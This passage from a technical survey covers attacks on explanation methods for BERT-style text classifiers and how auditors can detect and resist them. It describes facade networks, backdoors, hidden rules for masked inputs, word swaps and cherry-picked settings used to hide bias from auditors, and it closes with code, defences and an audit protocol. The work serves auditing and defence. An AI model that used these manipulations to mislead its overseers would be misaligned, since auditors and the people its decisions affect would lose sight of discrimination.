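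The researchers ran 46 attacks with samples of 200 cases on four datasets about crime, income and bank customers. The median attack reduced the sensitive feature's score by about 90% on COMPAS and on a marketing dataset, and by about 50% on the other two. In one example with income data, gender went from having the most negative score to ranking sixth. The auditor's tests consistently missed the manipulation, but they compared only the model's outputs, and the company had selected the samples to pass those tests.

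The attack does not apply directly to BERT. SHAP's text masker uses one fixed replacement for hidden words, so there is no background sample to bias. TransSHAP replaces hidden words with sampled ones, and a provider who controlled that sample would have similar freedom to bias it. Laberge and colleagues did not test TransSHAP or any other text method.

### What an auditor could notice

The most useful test for an altered model requires only the ability to query it. The auditor takes real letters, changes only the name or the pronouns, and compares the model's outputs. Both versions are natural texts, so a model like Slack and colleagues' would apply its biased rule to each, and neither a facade nor an attention penalty would hide the difference. However, the auditor has to suspect a particular word in advance and would miss discrimination based on other clues, such as the name of a women's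 college.

A second query test looks for a special rule for mask tokens. This code, which continues the earlier examples, hides one "the" in each text and counts how many labels change:

```python
def flip_rate(texts, word="the"):
    texts = [t for t in texts if f" {word} " in t]
    masked = [t.replace(f" {word} ", f" {tokenizer.mask_token} ", 1)
              for t in texts]
    before = predict_proba(texts).argmax(axis=1)
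    after = predict_proba(masked).argmax(axis=1)
    return (before != after).mean()
```

An ordinary classifier should change few labels when the auditor masks a single "the" in each text, while a model that switches rules on masked text may change a large share. A careful supplier could make the model switch only when a text contains several mask tokens, so the auditor should also try masking more of the unimportant words.

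The table lists further signs for each kind of access. The papers tested only some of these checks, and the rest follow from how the manipulations work.

| Manipulation | With queries | With the weights | With the training data or code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate rule for altered inputs | Outputs jump when mask tokens appear | A separate detector, unless the supplier trained it into the network | Masked or damaged texts with labels from the harmless rule |
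| Facade network | Nothing unusual | Integrated gradients disagree with plain gradients on nearly every text; separate blocks of weights, unless disguised | A second training objective; a freshly trained classifier has different gradients |
| Attention penalty | Predictions change with the hidden words | In simple models, very long vectors for those words | The penalty in the code; the texts look normal |
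| Backdoor | Nothing, unless a query contains the trigger | No obvious sign | The same odd phrase in many examples |
| Selected seed, mask token or baseline | Scores change under other settings | Gradient scores also change with the baseline | Nothing, since training was honest |
| Biased background sample | Scores change with a sample the auditor draws | The same | The full data, from which to draw that sample |

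Wang and colleagues consider their facade hard to find by inspection, even with access to the weights. However, the merged model has to normalise the two parts of each vector separately, which standard BERT code does not do, and this could reveal the facade. They also state that code for the larger BERT can run the merged model, which is hard to reconcile with the separate normalisation. An auditor should therefore check the code as well as the weights.

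Fine-tuning the suspect model might remove a facade, but as Wang and colleagues point out, it also changes the underlying classifier, so a different explanation afterwards would not prove that anyone had manipulated the original one. An auditor who has the training data can instead train several ordinary classifiers and measure how much their explanations overlap, as Zafar and colleagues did with pairs of classifiers. If the explanations from the supplier's model overlap far less with those from all the ordinary classifiers than those do with each other, the auditor has good reason to ask how the supplier trained the model.

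## Which explanation methods are easiest to manipulate

The answer depends on what the attacker controls. A supplier who can alter the model can redirect plain gradients on BERT almost at will, while integrated gradients mostly withstood the same attack. An author who can only swap words changes LIME and integrated gradients by about the same amount. The table gives the state of the evidence for each combination, where "transformers" means transformer text classifiers such as BERT:

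| Method | Word swaps | Altered models | Chosen settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, including ELI5 | Shown on transformers | Shown only on other data (tables) | Scores vary with the sample count on transformers; deliberate misuse not found |
| SHAP | Not found; random edits only | Shown only on other data (tables) | Scores vary with the replacement token on transformers; deliberate misuse shown only on tables |
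| Saliency | Shown on transformers | Shown on transformers, for the related gradient × input and SmoothGrad | Not found |
| Integrated gradients | Shown on transformers | Shown on transformers, but usually weak | Shown only on other data |
| Attention | Shown on transformers | Shown on transformers | Not found |

"Not found" is not evidence that a method is safe. SHAP has the fewest confirmed weaknesses on text, but researchers have also tested it least. Saliency and attention don't require the user to choose a baseline or random seed, but the user still decides how to merge word fragments and, for attention, which layer and heads to report.

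### Why results from different papers cannot be ranked

With under 10% of words replaced, ExplainFooler lowered the rank correlation of integrated gradients to 0.65 on film-review sentences. XAIFooler lowered LIME's to between 0.24 and 0.35 on full reviews. This gap does not by itself show that LIME is far easier to manipulate, because the integrated gradients figure covers every word of a sentence, while LIME's covers only the top five words of a long review. Even without an attack, LIME's figure is only 0.48 to 0.66.

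The attacks also have different constraints. ExplainFooler tries more synonyms per word than TextExplanationFooler and can replace the most important words, which XAIFooler leaves unchanged. Sinha and colleagues also ran LIME with far fewer samples than Burger and colleagues. Any of these differences could explain a lower correlation.

Two attacks can produce the same correlation between the old and new explanations, but one is better if it changes the text less. In one example from Ivankay and colleagues, two attacks edit a news item about Intel's wireless chips. The correlations are almost the same, at 0.27 and 0.28, but the text's similarity to the original is 0.98 after the first attack and 0.91 after the second. The paper's measure *k*, which divides the change in the explanation by the change in the text, is therefore 20 for the first attack and 4 for the second.

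Values of *k* from different implementations may not be comparable. The paper defines text distance as (1 − similarity)/2, but its published examples fit 1 − similarity. Anyone who follows the printed formula will get values of *k* about twice as high as the published ones.

Sarpong and Commey recommend holding all modelling choices constant when comparing explanations, and the same rule suits comparisons of attacks. A fair comparison would use the same classifier, texts, candidate words and similarity measure for every explainer, and would subtract the effect of random swaps separately for each.

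### What comparisons within one study show

Sinha and colleagues come closest to this for LIME and integrated gradients. These are the average rank correlations with under 10% of words replaced. The gap is the difference between random swaps and the attack:

| Texts and classifier | Integrated gradients, attack | Gap | LIME, attack | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences, DistilBERT | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.15 |
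| Film-review sentences, RoBERTa | 0.64 | 0.17 | 0.59 | 0.17 |
| Film-review sentences, BERT with adversarial training | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.15 |
| News, DistilBERT | 0.81 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.06 |
| News, RoBERTa | 0.73 | 0.09 | 0.58 | 0.03 |

On news text, LIME's correlations are much lower, but random swaps lower them nearly as much as the attack does. The average gap between the effects of the attack and random swaps is 0.13 for integrated gradients and 0.11 for LIME, so neither method is clearly easier to attack. Sampling noise may also have inflated LIME's gaps.

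Attention did better in the TextExplanationFooler experiments. Ivankay and colleagues write that attention in transformers "seems to be more robust" than other explanations, but they show the comparison only as curves, without a table of values. Their measure, Pearson correlation, may also make attention look more robust than it is. BERT often gives much of its attention to the classification and separator tokens, and including these in the correlation can hide large changes among the words. Suppose each of the two special tokens receives 40% of the attention, five words receive 1% each and five others 3% each. If an edit swaps the attention values of the two groups of words, the correlation is −1 over the ten words but 0.99 over all twelve tokens.

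The only direct comparison of SHAP and LIME on text uses random edits. Schoenegger and colleagues found SHAP more stable than LIME and Anchor, a method that looks for a few words that are enough to determine the label. SHAP's lead was smaller after edits than when the methods were rerun on unchanged text, where SHAP scored perfectly on the two deterministic detectors. SHAP also did best when similar documents received different labels and their explanations should differ, so its stability doesn't come from giving similar texts the same explanation regardless of the label.

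*Investigating the Impact of Model Instability on Explanations and Uncertainty* (2024) compares the stability of gradient methods under random noise, such as typing errors, synonyms and letters replaced by digits. Integrated gradients was typically the most stable, including on BERT and RoBERTa, but SmoothGrad was typically the most stable on two text-generating models, GPT-2 and OPT. Guided backpropagation was very unstable on every model except OPT. Random noise is a weaker test than an attack, so this ranking may not hold against someone who picks the synonyms that change the explanation most.

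The ranking is clearer when the model itself is altered. With the same merged BERT, the basic version of Wang and colleagues' facade controlled nearly every gradient × input explanation but very few integrated-gradients explanations. On tabular data, Slack and colleagues hid a biased feature from LIME more reliably than from SHAP.

No study ranks the methods by how much a provider could gain from choosing the settings. Such choices are hard to challenge because a provider could cite evidence for different settings. For example, *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) compares ways to fill in missing words when calculating Shapley values for BERT classifiers, and scores the resulting explanations by deleting important words. Random replacements worked better than replacements that fit the context on three datasets, but on two others, a reweighted version of the context-based method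 could beat plain random replacement.

### When a changed explanation is correct

In the word-swap results above, a changed explanation counts as a success for the attacker. *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) objects that the classifier may have used different words after the edit, in which case a faithful explanation should change.

They argue that an unchanged label is weak evidence that the classifier's reasoning is unchanged. With two labels, even a classifier that reasoned at random would give the same label half the time. Neural networks also treat some near-identical inputs very differently, which is why attacks on predictions work. A search through thousands of edits is likely to find cases where the reasoning changed but the label did not.

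In the toy classifier for "not very good", replacing "good" with a synonym changed the sign of the third word's Shapley value, although the output for the full sentence stayed the same. The values were computed without sampling error, so both explanations are correct by Shapley's definition. By the limit derived earlier, exact Shapley values can change a lot only if the classifier's output on at least one partly masked copy of the text also changes a lot.

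Ju and colleagues also tested the objection on a trained model. They built a classifier in two parts so that they could tell which words it relied on without using an attribution method, since the reliability of those methods was in question. The first part selects about 20% of the words in a film-review sentence, and the second chooses the label from those words alone, so the label can depend directly only on them. The researchers then searched for synonym swaps that kept the label but changed the selection as much as possible, counting a synonym as the same word as the one it replaced.

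| Words replaced | Similarity of the two selections (F1) | Texts with no selected word in common |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.32 | 31.8% |
| 20% | 0.18 | 50.5% |

Two random selections of a fifth of the words would have a similarity of about 0.20, so after 20% of the words changed, the selections overlapped no more than random ones would. On sentence pairs from MNLI, where the model selects 40% of the words, the similarity also fell to about chance level, with values of 0.37 and 0.43 on the two test sets.

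This is good evidence that a classifier can predict the same label while relying on different words, but it doesn't show how often an ordinary BERT does so. The two-part model must either keep or discard each word, so a slight change in a word's rank can remove it from the selection, while BERT can give the word slightly less influence. The experiment also has no control with random swaps.

In a second experiment, Ju and colleagues tested an ordinary BERT that answers multiple-choice questions about a passage. When they deleted the question, the model kept its answer on 64% of the test items. A person would normally need the question, so readers can't assume that a classifier reaches the same answer as they do for the same reasons.

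### The reply from similar inputs and equal outputs

Defenders of the attacks can appeal to Jacovi and Goldberg's prediction assumption, which states that on similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar. If this is true, an explainer that gives very different explanations for similar inputs and outputs is unfaithful. Ivankay and colleagues rely on this inference in both of their papers when they conclude that the explanations are unfaithful.

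Jacovi and Goldberg offer less support for the assumption than this use of their paper suggests. They observed that other researchers' tests depend on it and left its validity to later work. They also note that robustness tests are hard to apply to language because words cannot change by tiny amounts. Ju and colleagues' two-part model is a counterexample to the assumption if its edited sentences count as similar inputs.

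The reply is weakest when the classifier's confidence falls. In ExplainFooler's example of a tedious film, the log-odds of the negative label fall from 3.89 to 0.28. SHAP and integrated gradients divide the difference between the output and a baseline output among the words, so their scores must change unless the baseline output falls by the same amount. The ranking of the words could stay the same if all the scores shrank together, but there is little reason to expect that. Ju and colleagues recommend leaving low-confidence predictions out of such tests. This would not exclude every attack, since RoBERTa stayed confident throughout Sinha and colleagues' experiments.

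Ju and colleagues also suggest testing explainers on classifiers trained to withstand attacks, because such classifiers should reason more consistently. Sinha and colleagues' results for BERT with adversarial training partly test this idea. After four swaps on film-review sentences, its average confidence was higher than DistilBERT's (0.91 versus 0.82), but its explanations changed more, possibly because the training rewarded the model for keeping the label regardless of which words it used.

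The reply also fails when the edit changes the meaning, as when "clinton" replaces "rumsfeld". The papers mostly used software to check whether the meaning survived. Sinha and colleagues used perplexity and a grammar checker, which found about 0.5 to 0.8 more errors per film-review sentence after editing, depending on the classifier. For TextExplanationFooler, the embeddings of the original and edited sentences had a similarity above 0.7 in most cases. But "newspaper the delete key" has a similarity of 0.8 to "press the delete key", so a score above 0.7 is poor evidence that a sentence still makes sense. Human ratings would be more convincing, but these papers report none.

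Manna and Sett (2024), in *Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations*, accept the objection and test the other half of the prediction assumption. They make small edits that change the label, and expect a faithful explanation to change with it. They test six explainers on BERT and DistilBERT, using synonym swaps, misspellings, and changes to details such as names and numbers. They keep an edited text only if the classifier gives the new label a probability of at least 0.70. Without this rule, even a shift in probability from 0.51 to 0.49 would count as a new decision.

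They describe passing their test as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness, because an explainer that returned random scores would pass. An explainer that always ranked words by their position in the text would fail, but it would look perfectly robust to synonym swaps. Testing both kinds of edit rules out both explainers.

The objection matters less for the other kinds of manipulation. If a provider picks a favourable seed or baseline, the text and the model stay fixed, so the classifier's reasoning cannot have changed. For altered models, Ju and colleagues reply that the attacks work only when people use explainers without knowing the model's structure. They see no compelling reason to do that, but the bank that buys a classifier has one if it can only query the model and cannot inspect its structure.

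Whether the objection is right in a given case affects where the fault lies. If the classifier stopped using "joint" when a patient wrote "becomes" instead of "gets", the explanation is accurate and the classifier needs fixing. If the classifier still uses "joint", the explainer is at fault. Either way, the patient's wording has changed the explanation the doctor sees.

### Masking the top words in both texts

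A masking test can help to tell these two cases apart. It takes the top words from the old explanation and from the new one, masks each set in both versions of the text, and measures how far the log-odds of the label fall. One-for-one swaps keep every word in its position, so the same positions can be masked in both versions. Here are two invented outcomes:

| Masked positions | Original text | Edited text, outcome A | Edited text, outcome B |
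|---|---|---|---|
| Top three in the old explanation | 2.5 | 0.9 | 2.4 |
| Top three in the new explanation | 0.8 | 2.3 | 0.7 |

In outcome A, the words from the new explanation matter more in the edited text, so the classifier probably now relies on different words and the new explanation reflects this. In outcome B, the old words still matter most, so the new explanation is misleading. The column for the original text shows whether the old explanation was reasonable.

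This code continues the word-swap attack and its `explain` function:

```python
words = text.split()
edited, _ = attack(words, candidates)

def top(scores, k=3):
    return set(np.argsort(scores)[::-1][:k])

def fall(words, positions):
    masked = [tokenizer.mask_token if i in positions else w
              for i, w in enumerate(words)]
    p = predict_proba([" ".join(words), " ".join(masked)])[:, label]
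    p = np.clip(p, 1e-6, 1 - 1e-6)
    z = np.log(p / (1 - p))
    return z[0] - z[1]

old, new = top(explain(words)), top(explain(edited))
for version in (words, edited):
    print(fall(version, old), fall(version, new))
```

Masking random sets of three words shows how large a fall to expect just from damaging the text. Sinha et al. and Ivankay et al. measured how much the explanations changed but did not report a before-and-after test like this one, so we can't tell from their results how many of the new explanations were wrong.

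The test has a weakness that Ju and colleagues demonstrate with three attribution methods on a BERT film-review classifier. Leave-one-out deletes a word. Marg replaces it with words that BERT considers likely and averages the results. HEDGE scores a phrase by replacing the rest of the sentence with padding tokens. Each method won when the test altered the text in a similar way (higher is better):

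| What the test does | Leave-one-out | Marg | HEDGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes the top words | **0.541** | 0.477 | 0.466 |
| Replaces the top words with BERT's suggestions | 0.378 | **0.391** | 0.324 |
| Replaces the unimportant words with padding | 0.935 | 0.928 | **0.978** |

This bias affects the before-and-after test less because the test uses the same explainer for both texts. The choice of mask can still affect the result, particularly for SHAP, which hides words with the same mask token by default. A tester should repeat the test by deleting the words or replacing them with BERT's suggestions, and draw a conclusion only if the results agree.

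Sarpong and Commey describe a protocol by Bastings and colleagues that avoids the problem by giving the classifier a known reason for its predictions. The researcher adds an artificial word to the training texts so that it predicts the label, then verifies that the trained model uses it. A word-swap attack could then change everything except that word. If adding or removing the word still flips the label of the edited text, but the explanation no longer ranks the word near the top, the explanation is wrong. However, a classifier with one dominant clue is simpler than most real ones, so its explanations may be easier to get right.

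## Making explanations harder to manipulate

The easiest protections limit the choices of the person who runs the explainer. Protecting an explanation against a text's author usually means retraining the classifier or replacing it with a slower one. No single measure protects against all three of the author, the supplier and the person running the explainer.

### Enough samples and no choice of seed

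A provider gains from choosing a seed only if different seeds give different explanations. Averaging the scores of several runs removes much of that difference. If two single runs have a correlation of ρ, two averages of *R* runs each have a correlation of about

$$\rho_R = \frac{R\rho}{1+(R-1)\rho}$$

Psychologists use the Spearman–Brown formula to predict how much more reliable a longer test would be, and it can also predict how much more consistent explanations would be if averaged over several runs. On Yelp reviews, KernelSHAP with 2,000 samples had a correlation of 0.37 between runs. The formula predicts 0.70 for averages of four runs, and Yang and colleagues measured 0.63 for single runs with 8,000 samples. Reaching 0.90 would take 16 runs, or about nine minutes per review on their hardware.

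For short texts, a better option is to run the classifier on every subset of the words, which gives exact Shapley values and leaves no random seed to choose. A text of 12 words has 4,096 subsets, so this takes less computing than one default LIME explanation. Each extra word doubles the number of subsets, so the method stops being practical at around 16 words.

Averaging removes only sampling noise. The scores still depend on what replaces a hidden word, and an author can still change them with synonyms.

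The provider should also publish the configuration before explaining any text, including the model file, the library version, the label and unit explained, the mask token or baseline, the number of samples, and the rule for merging word fragments. The auditor then draws the seeds. Publishing the configuration takes almost no effort, but it doesn't prevent a provider from trying forty configurations in private and publishing the most convenient one. The auditor should therefore rerun some explanations with a second mask token or baseline of their own choice.

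### Why agreement between methods is not proof

Running a second explanation method that works differently can expose an attack aimed at the first. If a supplier has manipulated a model's plain gradients, for example, SHAP should give different scores. The second method typically adds a few hundred model runs per text.

Two explanation methods that agree may share the same weakness. *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) used LIME and SHAP to explain a large language model's predictions on Banking77, a dataset of customers' questions to a bank. Their scores had a correlation of 0.8. Both methods highlighted words closely associated with the correct label, but many of the words that LIME scored highly for one label also scored highly for similar labels. A small classifier trained without these scores made most of its errors among those labels.

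In one example from the paper, the words "set" and "alarm" suggest a request to set an alarm, but "check" shows that the user only wants to know about an existing one. LIME and SHAP both measured how each word affected the probability of one label, and the language model had no list of the competing labels. Because both explanations lacked the same information, their agreement could not reveal that it was missing.

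LIME and SHAP both hide words, so a model with a separate rule for masked text can mislead them. Integrated gradients is a better cross-check for detecting this attack than using one of them to check the other, although its results depend on the baseline.

### Training for stable explanations

A classifier's owner can train it so that small edits change its explanations less. Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2020), in *FAR*, add a penalty for unstable explanations to the usual training loss:

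$$\min_\theta \sum_{x} \Big\{ \ell(x,y) + \lambda \max_{\lVert \tilde{x}-x\rVert_\infty<\varepsilon} \frac{1-r\big(\text{IG}(\tilde{x}),\,\text{IG}(x)\big)}{2} \Big\}$$

The first term, ℓ, is the ordinary prediction error. The second is based on a search for the small edit that most reduces *r*, the Pearson correlation between the integrated gradients of the original and the edited input. Training then adjusts the network so that even this edit has little effect. The parameter λ sets how much stability counts relative to accuracy.

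All the experiments in *FAR* used images. This table compares normal training with the penalty above. An attack then tried to change the explanations, and the last two columns show how similar they remained:

| Images | Accuracy | Share of top pixels kept | Kendall correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.4 → 98.4 | 0.43 → 0.76 | 0.10 → 0.72 |
| Clothing | 91.5 → 89.8 | 0.43 → 0.80 | 0.20 → 0.82 |
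| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 89.9 → 73.7 | 0.17 → 0.86 | −0.02 → 0.70 |
| Traffic signs | 98.5 → 95.6 | 0.39 → 0.75 | 0.19 → 0.79 |
| Larger photographs (Restricted ImageNet) | 89.1 → 88.4 | 0.08 → 0.91 | 0.20 → 0.78 |

Explanations became far more stable on every dataset, but accuracy fell by between 0.7 and 16.2 percentage points. Anyone who wants to use the method therefore has to measure the loss on their own data.

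The penalty protects the explanation but not the label. On four of the five datasets, an attack on the label reduced the network's accuracy to below 1%. A second version of the method also trains on edits that raise the prediction error. It made the labels harder to attack, but on four of the five datasets it lowered accuracy more than the first version did.

Training is slow because each example needs its own attack. Ivankay and colleagues used seven attack steps. If integrated gradients uses 50 points per step, each example needs at least 350 forward and backward passes, plus the second derivatives for the attack.

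Another weakness is that the penalty rewards stable explanations whether or not they are faithful, so a network could satisfy it with stable but misleading gradients. The method also lets the trainer supply a target explanation for each input. This is meant for datasets where people have marked the correct reasons, but a supplier could use it to train the network to give false ones, much as the backdoor attack does.

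#### The same training on medical text

In *DARE*, Ivankay, Rigotti and Frossard (2023) apply the idea to medical text classifiers. Their attack ranks words by how strongly a small change in their embeddings would alter the explanation, then uses a language model to suggest replacements. They measure the distance between the original and altered texts with an encoder trained on medical language, since a general one may miss differences that matter to a doctor. The datasets are 215,063 patient reviews of drugs, 1,852 cancer research abstracts, and hospital discharge summaries that average 2,500 words.

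One of the reviews describes five months on the antidepressant Zoloft. The attack replaced one word for each of three classifiers, and every classifier kept its prediction with a probability of 1.0:

| Training | Replacement | Similarity of the explanations | Medical similarity of the texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | happier → anything | −0.32 | 0.99 |
| Adversarial | happier → stronger | −0.05 | 0.96 |
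| FAR | sexual → nerve | 0.79 | 0.93 |

The explanation similarity is a cosine, so 1 means the same pattern of scores and −1 means the reverse. FAR increased this similarity a lot, while adversarial training alone increased it only slightly. In ExplainFooler's experiments, an adversarially trained BERT had less stable explanations than the other classifiers, so training a text classifier for stable labels does not reliably make its explanations stable.

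This is a single review, and the medical encoder did not detect every change of meaning. Replacing "sexual dysfunction" with "nerve dysfunction" changes the side effect, yet the two texts have a similarity of 0.93. A doctor would want the explanation to change too. A classifier trained to keep its explanation the same after such swaps could learn to ignore important distinctions.

### What multiplicative smoothing guarantees

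Training makes attacks less successful, but a stronger attack may still work. With a guarantee, no change within a defined class can manipulate the explanation, however the attacker searches for one.

Anton Xue, Rajeev Alur and Eric Wong proposed multiplicative smoothing in 2023 for explanations that select a few words as sufficient for the label. Such an explanation is of little use if showing the classifier one more word of the text would change its decision. The method therefore makes copies of the text, keeping each visible word with probability λ and hiding it otherwise, and averages the classifier's outputs over the copies.

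Revealing one more word can change this average by at most λ, because the new word is hidden again in a share 1 − λ of the copies. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the averages for the two most likely labels, revealing any *m* further words cannot change the label as long as

$$p_1 - p_2 > 2m\lambda$$

With λ = 0.2 and averages of 0.95 and 0.05, adding any two extra words cannot change the label. A smaller λ extends the guarantee to more words but gives the classifier less text. The guarantee also covers only words already in the text, so it doesn't apply if one of them is replaced with a synonym.

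### EnsembleSHAP's random-subset classifier

EnsembleSHAP does address altered words, but only for a special kind of classifier. That classifier makes many copies of a text, each showing a random selection of *k* of its *d* words, with mask tokens in place of the others. A BERT model fine-tuned on masked text assigns a label to each copy, and the label with the most votes wins. A word's score is

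$$\alpha_i = \frac{1}{d}\,\Pr(\text{a copy votes for the winning label} \mid \text{word } i \text{ is visible})$$

The toy classifier for "not very good" shows how this works with two visible words per copy:

| Visible words | Probability of "positive" | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| not, very | 0.40 | negative |
| not, good | 0.20 | negative |
| very, good | 0.95 | positive |

"Negative" wins by two votes to one. Both copies that show "not" vote negative, so its score is 1/3. "Very" and "good" each score 1/6, because only one of the two copies that show each word votes negative. The scores add up to 2/3, the winning label's share of the votes. No score can be below zero, and even a word with no influence gets a positive score, so only the ranking is informative. Wang and Jia prove that this ranking matches the ranking by Shapley values of the voting classifier.

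Computing the scores takes 0.02 to 0.03 seconds because they reuse votes that the classifier has already counted. Running LIME or SHAP on the voting classifier could take a million BERT runs, because BERT would have to process 1,000 copies of each of 1,000 altered texts.

The voting itself takes 1,000 BERT runs per prediction by default, each on a copy of the text with 80% of the words hidden. Accuracy was 79.0% on film-review sentences, 85.5% on full reviews and 91.0% on news, measured on 200 texts of each type. An ordinary BERT in the facade experiments scored 92.7% on film-review sentences.

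#### The guarantee, step by step

The guarantee covers an attacker who changes the label by altering at most *T* words. It sets a minimum for how many of the altered words appear among the *e* highest-scoring words in the new explanation.

Suppose a text has 20 words and each copy shows four of them. The classifier assigns the original label to 56% of the copies and another label to 44%, and the second label's share is also 44% among the copies that show any given word.

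1. To change the label, the attacker must switch at least 6% of all copies.
2. If the attacker alters one word, only copies that show this word can switch, and these are 20% of the total.
3. At least 30% of the altered word's copies must therefore switch, which raises the new label's share among them from 44% to at least 74%.
4. Any other word shares only 3 in 19 of its copies with the altered word, so the new label's share among its copies can rise to at most 60%.

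The altered word must therefore rank first in the new explanation. Wang and Jia extend this reasoning to several altered words. They use 10,000 copies for the guarantee and allow for sampling error, so the bounds hold with 99% confidence.

The guaranteed detection rates for text appear only as curves. The rates rise when the explanation reports more words and fall when the attacker may alter more words. For images, when the explanation reports the top 5% of patches, the guaranteed rate on three datasets was 86–96% for one altered patch and 63–84% for five.

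For text, they also ran actual attacks and measured what share of the altered or inserted words appeared in the top ten:

| Attack | Texts | LIME | Shapley values | EnsembleSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym swaps | Film-review sentences | 0.57 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| | Film reviews | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| | News | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Inserted trigger words | Film-review sentences | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
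| | Film reviews | 0.09 | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| | News | 0.28 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

The sentences average about 21 words, so ten words chosen at random would include nearly half of the altered ones. EnsembleSHAP did about as well as Shapley values on synonym swaps and was clearly better at finding trigger words in long reviews. The comparison also favours EnsembleSHAP, because the researchers ran LIME and Shapley values on the underlying BERT, not on the voting classifier whose label had changed.

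#### Why an ordinary BERT is not covered

The second step of the argument fails for an ordinary BERT, which makes one prediction from the full text, so a single altered word can affect the whole result. The guarantee would therefore not apply to EnsembleSHAP scores calculated for such a model.

The guarantee also does not apply to the word swaps in most of the earlier sections. Those swaps keep the label, so no copies have to switch labels and the altered words need not rise in the explanation. The counting argument still limits how far other words' scores can move. In the 20-word example, one swap can change the winning label's share among another word's copies by at most 16 percentage points, and two swaps by at most 30. But words with similar shares can still change places in the explanation.

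A moderator also can't calculate the guarantee, because it depends on the votes on the original text and the moderator has only the altered one. An operator can therefore use the guarantee to estimate how well the system would expose attacks on a test set, but not to certify the explanation of a suspicious post.

### Defences against altered models

A supplier's separate rule for altered inputs works only if the model can recognise them. An auditor can make recognition harder by filling the gap left by each hidden word with a plausible word before the text reaches the classifier:

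```python
from transformers import AutoModelForMaskedLM

name = "bert-base-uncased"
mlm_tok = AutoTokenizer.from_pretrained(name)
mlm = AutoModelForMaskedLM.from_pretrained(name).eval()

def filled_proba(texts, batch_size=64):
    texts = [t.replace(tokenizer.mask_token, mlm_tok.mask_token)
             for t in texts]
    filled = []
    for i in range(0, len(texts), batch_size):
        enc = mlm_tok(texts[i:i + batch_size], padding=True,
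                      truncation=True, return_tensors="pt")
        ids = enc["input_ids"].clone()
        gaps = ids == mlm_tok.mask_token_id
        with torch.no_grad():
            logits = mlm(**enc).logits[gaps]
        ids[gaps] = torch.distributions.Categorical(logits=logits).sample()
        filled += mlm_tok.batch_decode(ids, skip_special_tokens=True)
    return predict_proba(filled)
```

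LIME can call `filled_proba` instead of `predict_proba`, with `bow=False` and the mask token as before. This roughly doubles the computing time. The language model used here works in lower case, so a classifier that distinguishes capitals needs a different language model.

The scores also change meaning, because they now compare each word with its likely replacements. A predictable word such as "key" in "press the delete key" may score close to zero because the language model often puts it back. The code fills each gap independently, so heavily masked copies still read badly. A supplier who expected this defence could train a detector on filled texts, although these should be harder to tell from real ones.

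An auditor can also test for a hidden rule by comparing explanations made with mask tokens, deletions and filled gaps. If the model reacts to the mask token itself, the mask-token explanation should differ sharply from the other two. A difference does not prove manipulation, because ordinary classifiers also react to unfamiliar tokens. The auditor can check whether the difference is unusually large by making the same comparison on a few classifiers that someone else trained for the same task.

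Another approach, used in *Rule of Thumb*, avoids altered inputs by learning from a model's recorded decisions on real data. The explainer fits a function that adds up a contribution from each feature, and trains it with random features missing so that the function can predict the decision from partial information. A feature is important if knowing it changes that prediction a lot. Since the model never receives an altered text, a separate rule for such texts has no effect.

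In an audit, a supplier who selects the recorded decisions could bias the result of Rawal and colleagues' method. Their claim that it is invulnerable to the attacks that affect other explainers is therefore too strong for this use. The method also measures what predicts a decision, which may not be what the model uses. If claimants from one district often mention flooding, "flooding" may score highly even when the model uses only the district.

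An auditor with access to the weights can run integrated gradients and compare the results with plain gradients, as described earlier. The auditor should also record a cryptographic hash of the model file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and check that the model in use has the same hash. Otherwise the supplier could submit a clean model for inspection and deploy another. A buyer with labelled data can avoid relying on a supplier by fine-tuning a public BERT model, though the buyer must still trust whoever published the original BERT.

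### Attackers who know about the defence

Some of the attackers in earlier sections had already adapted to a likely defence. For example, the facade's designers found a way to weaken the protection that integrated gradients gives, and the company with the biased background sample ran the auditor's tests in advance.

The evaluations of the protections are mostly less demanding. *FAR* tests its networks with the same kind of gradient search it uses in training, although with a different measure of similarity. The search depends on a parameter that smooths the network's second derivatives. At extreme values, those derivatives vanished and the search stopped finding good edits, so a network could appear robust only because the attack had failed. In EnsembleSHAP's tests, the synonym attack chose its words using the underlying BERT instead of the voting classifier. A stronger attack might lower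 the detection rates, but the mathematical guarantee would still hold.

In a fair test, the attacker can optimise against the complete defended system. For example, if the explanation averages ten LIME runs, the word-swap search should score its candidates with that average. The search then takes ten times as much computation, which itself provides some protection.

### An audit protocol

The following steps are in order of effort:

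1. Publish the configuration and the threshold for a changed explanation.
2. Explain the text ten times with seeds that the auditor draws, and measure how much the runs differ. Use more samples if they differ too much to be useful.
3. Repeat the explanation with a second method and a second mask token or baseline.
4. Replace names, pronouns and other sensitive words with natural alternatives, and record how the prediction changes.
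5. Mask a few unimportant words and look for sudden changes in the output.
6. Run a word-swap attack and a control with random swaps, and have someone check that the edited texts keep their meaning.
7. If the explanation changes, mask the old and new top words in both texts to see which explanation is right.

Steps 4 and 5 matter most for a model from an outside supplier. Steps 6 and 7 are for texts whose authors have something to gain, such as posts awaiting moderation.

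Suppose an insurer's classifier reads "Mrs Okafor reported water damage to her kitchen two days after the storm" and recommends an investigation. The auditor wants to know whether the claimant's name affected the decision. All the numbers in this sample report are invented:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Prediction | "Investigate", probability 0.80 (log-odds 1.39) |
| SHAP, mask tokens, log-odds | days +0.66, two +0.48, storm +0.31; Okafor +0.04 |
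| LIME, mask tokens, ten seeds | Mean similarity between runs 0.91; "Okafor" in the top five in one run |
| Integrated gradients, padding baseline | days, two, damage; "Okafor" eighth |
| LIME, gaps filled by a language model, ten seeds | "Okafor" first in all ten runs |
| 20 other Nigerian surnames | Average log-odds 1.34 |
| 20 English surnames | Average log-odds 0.21 |
| "the" masked | Log-odds 1.35 |
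| Best word swap (storm → tempest) | Label unchanged; rank correlation of SHAP scores 0.71 |
| 20 random synonym swaps | Label unchanged; rank correlations 0.74 to 0.96 |

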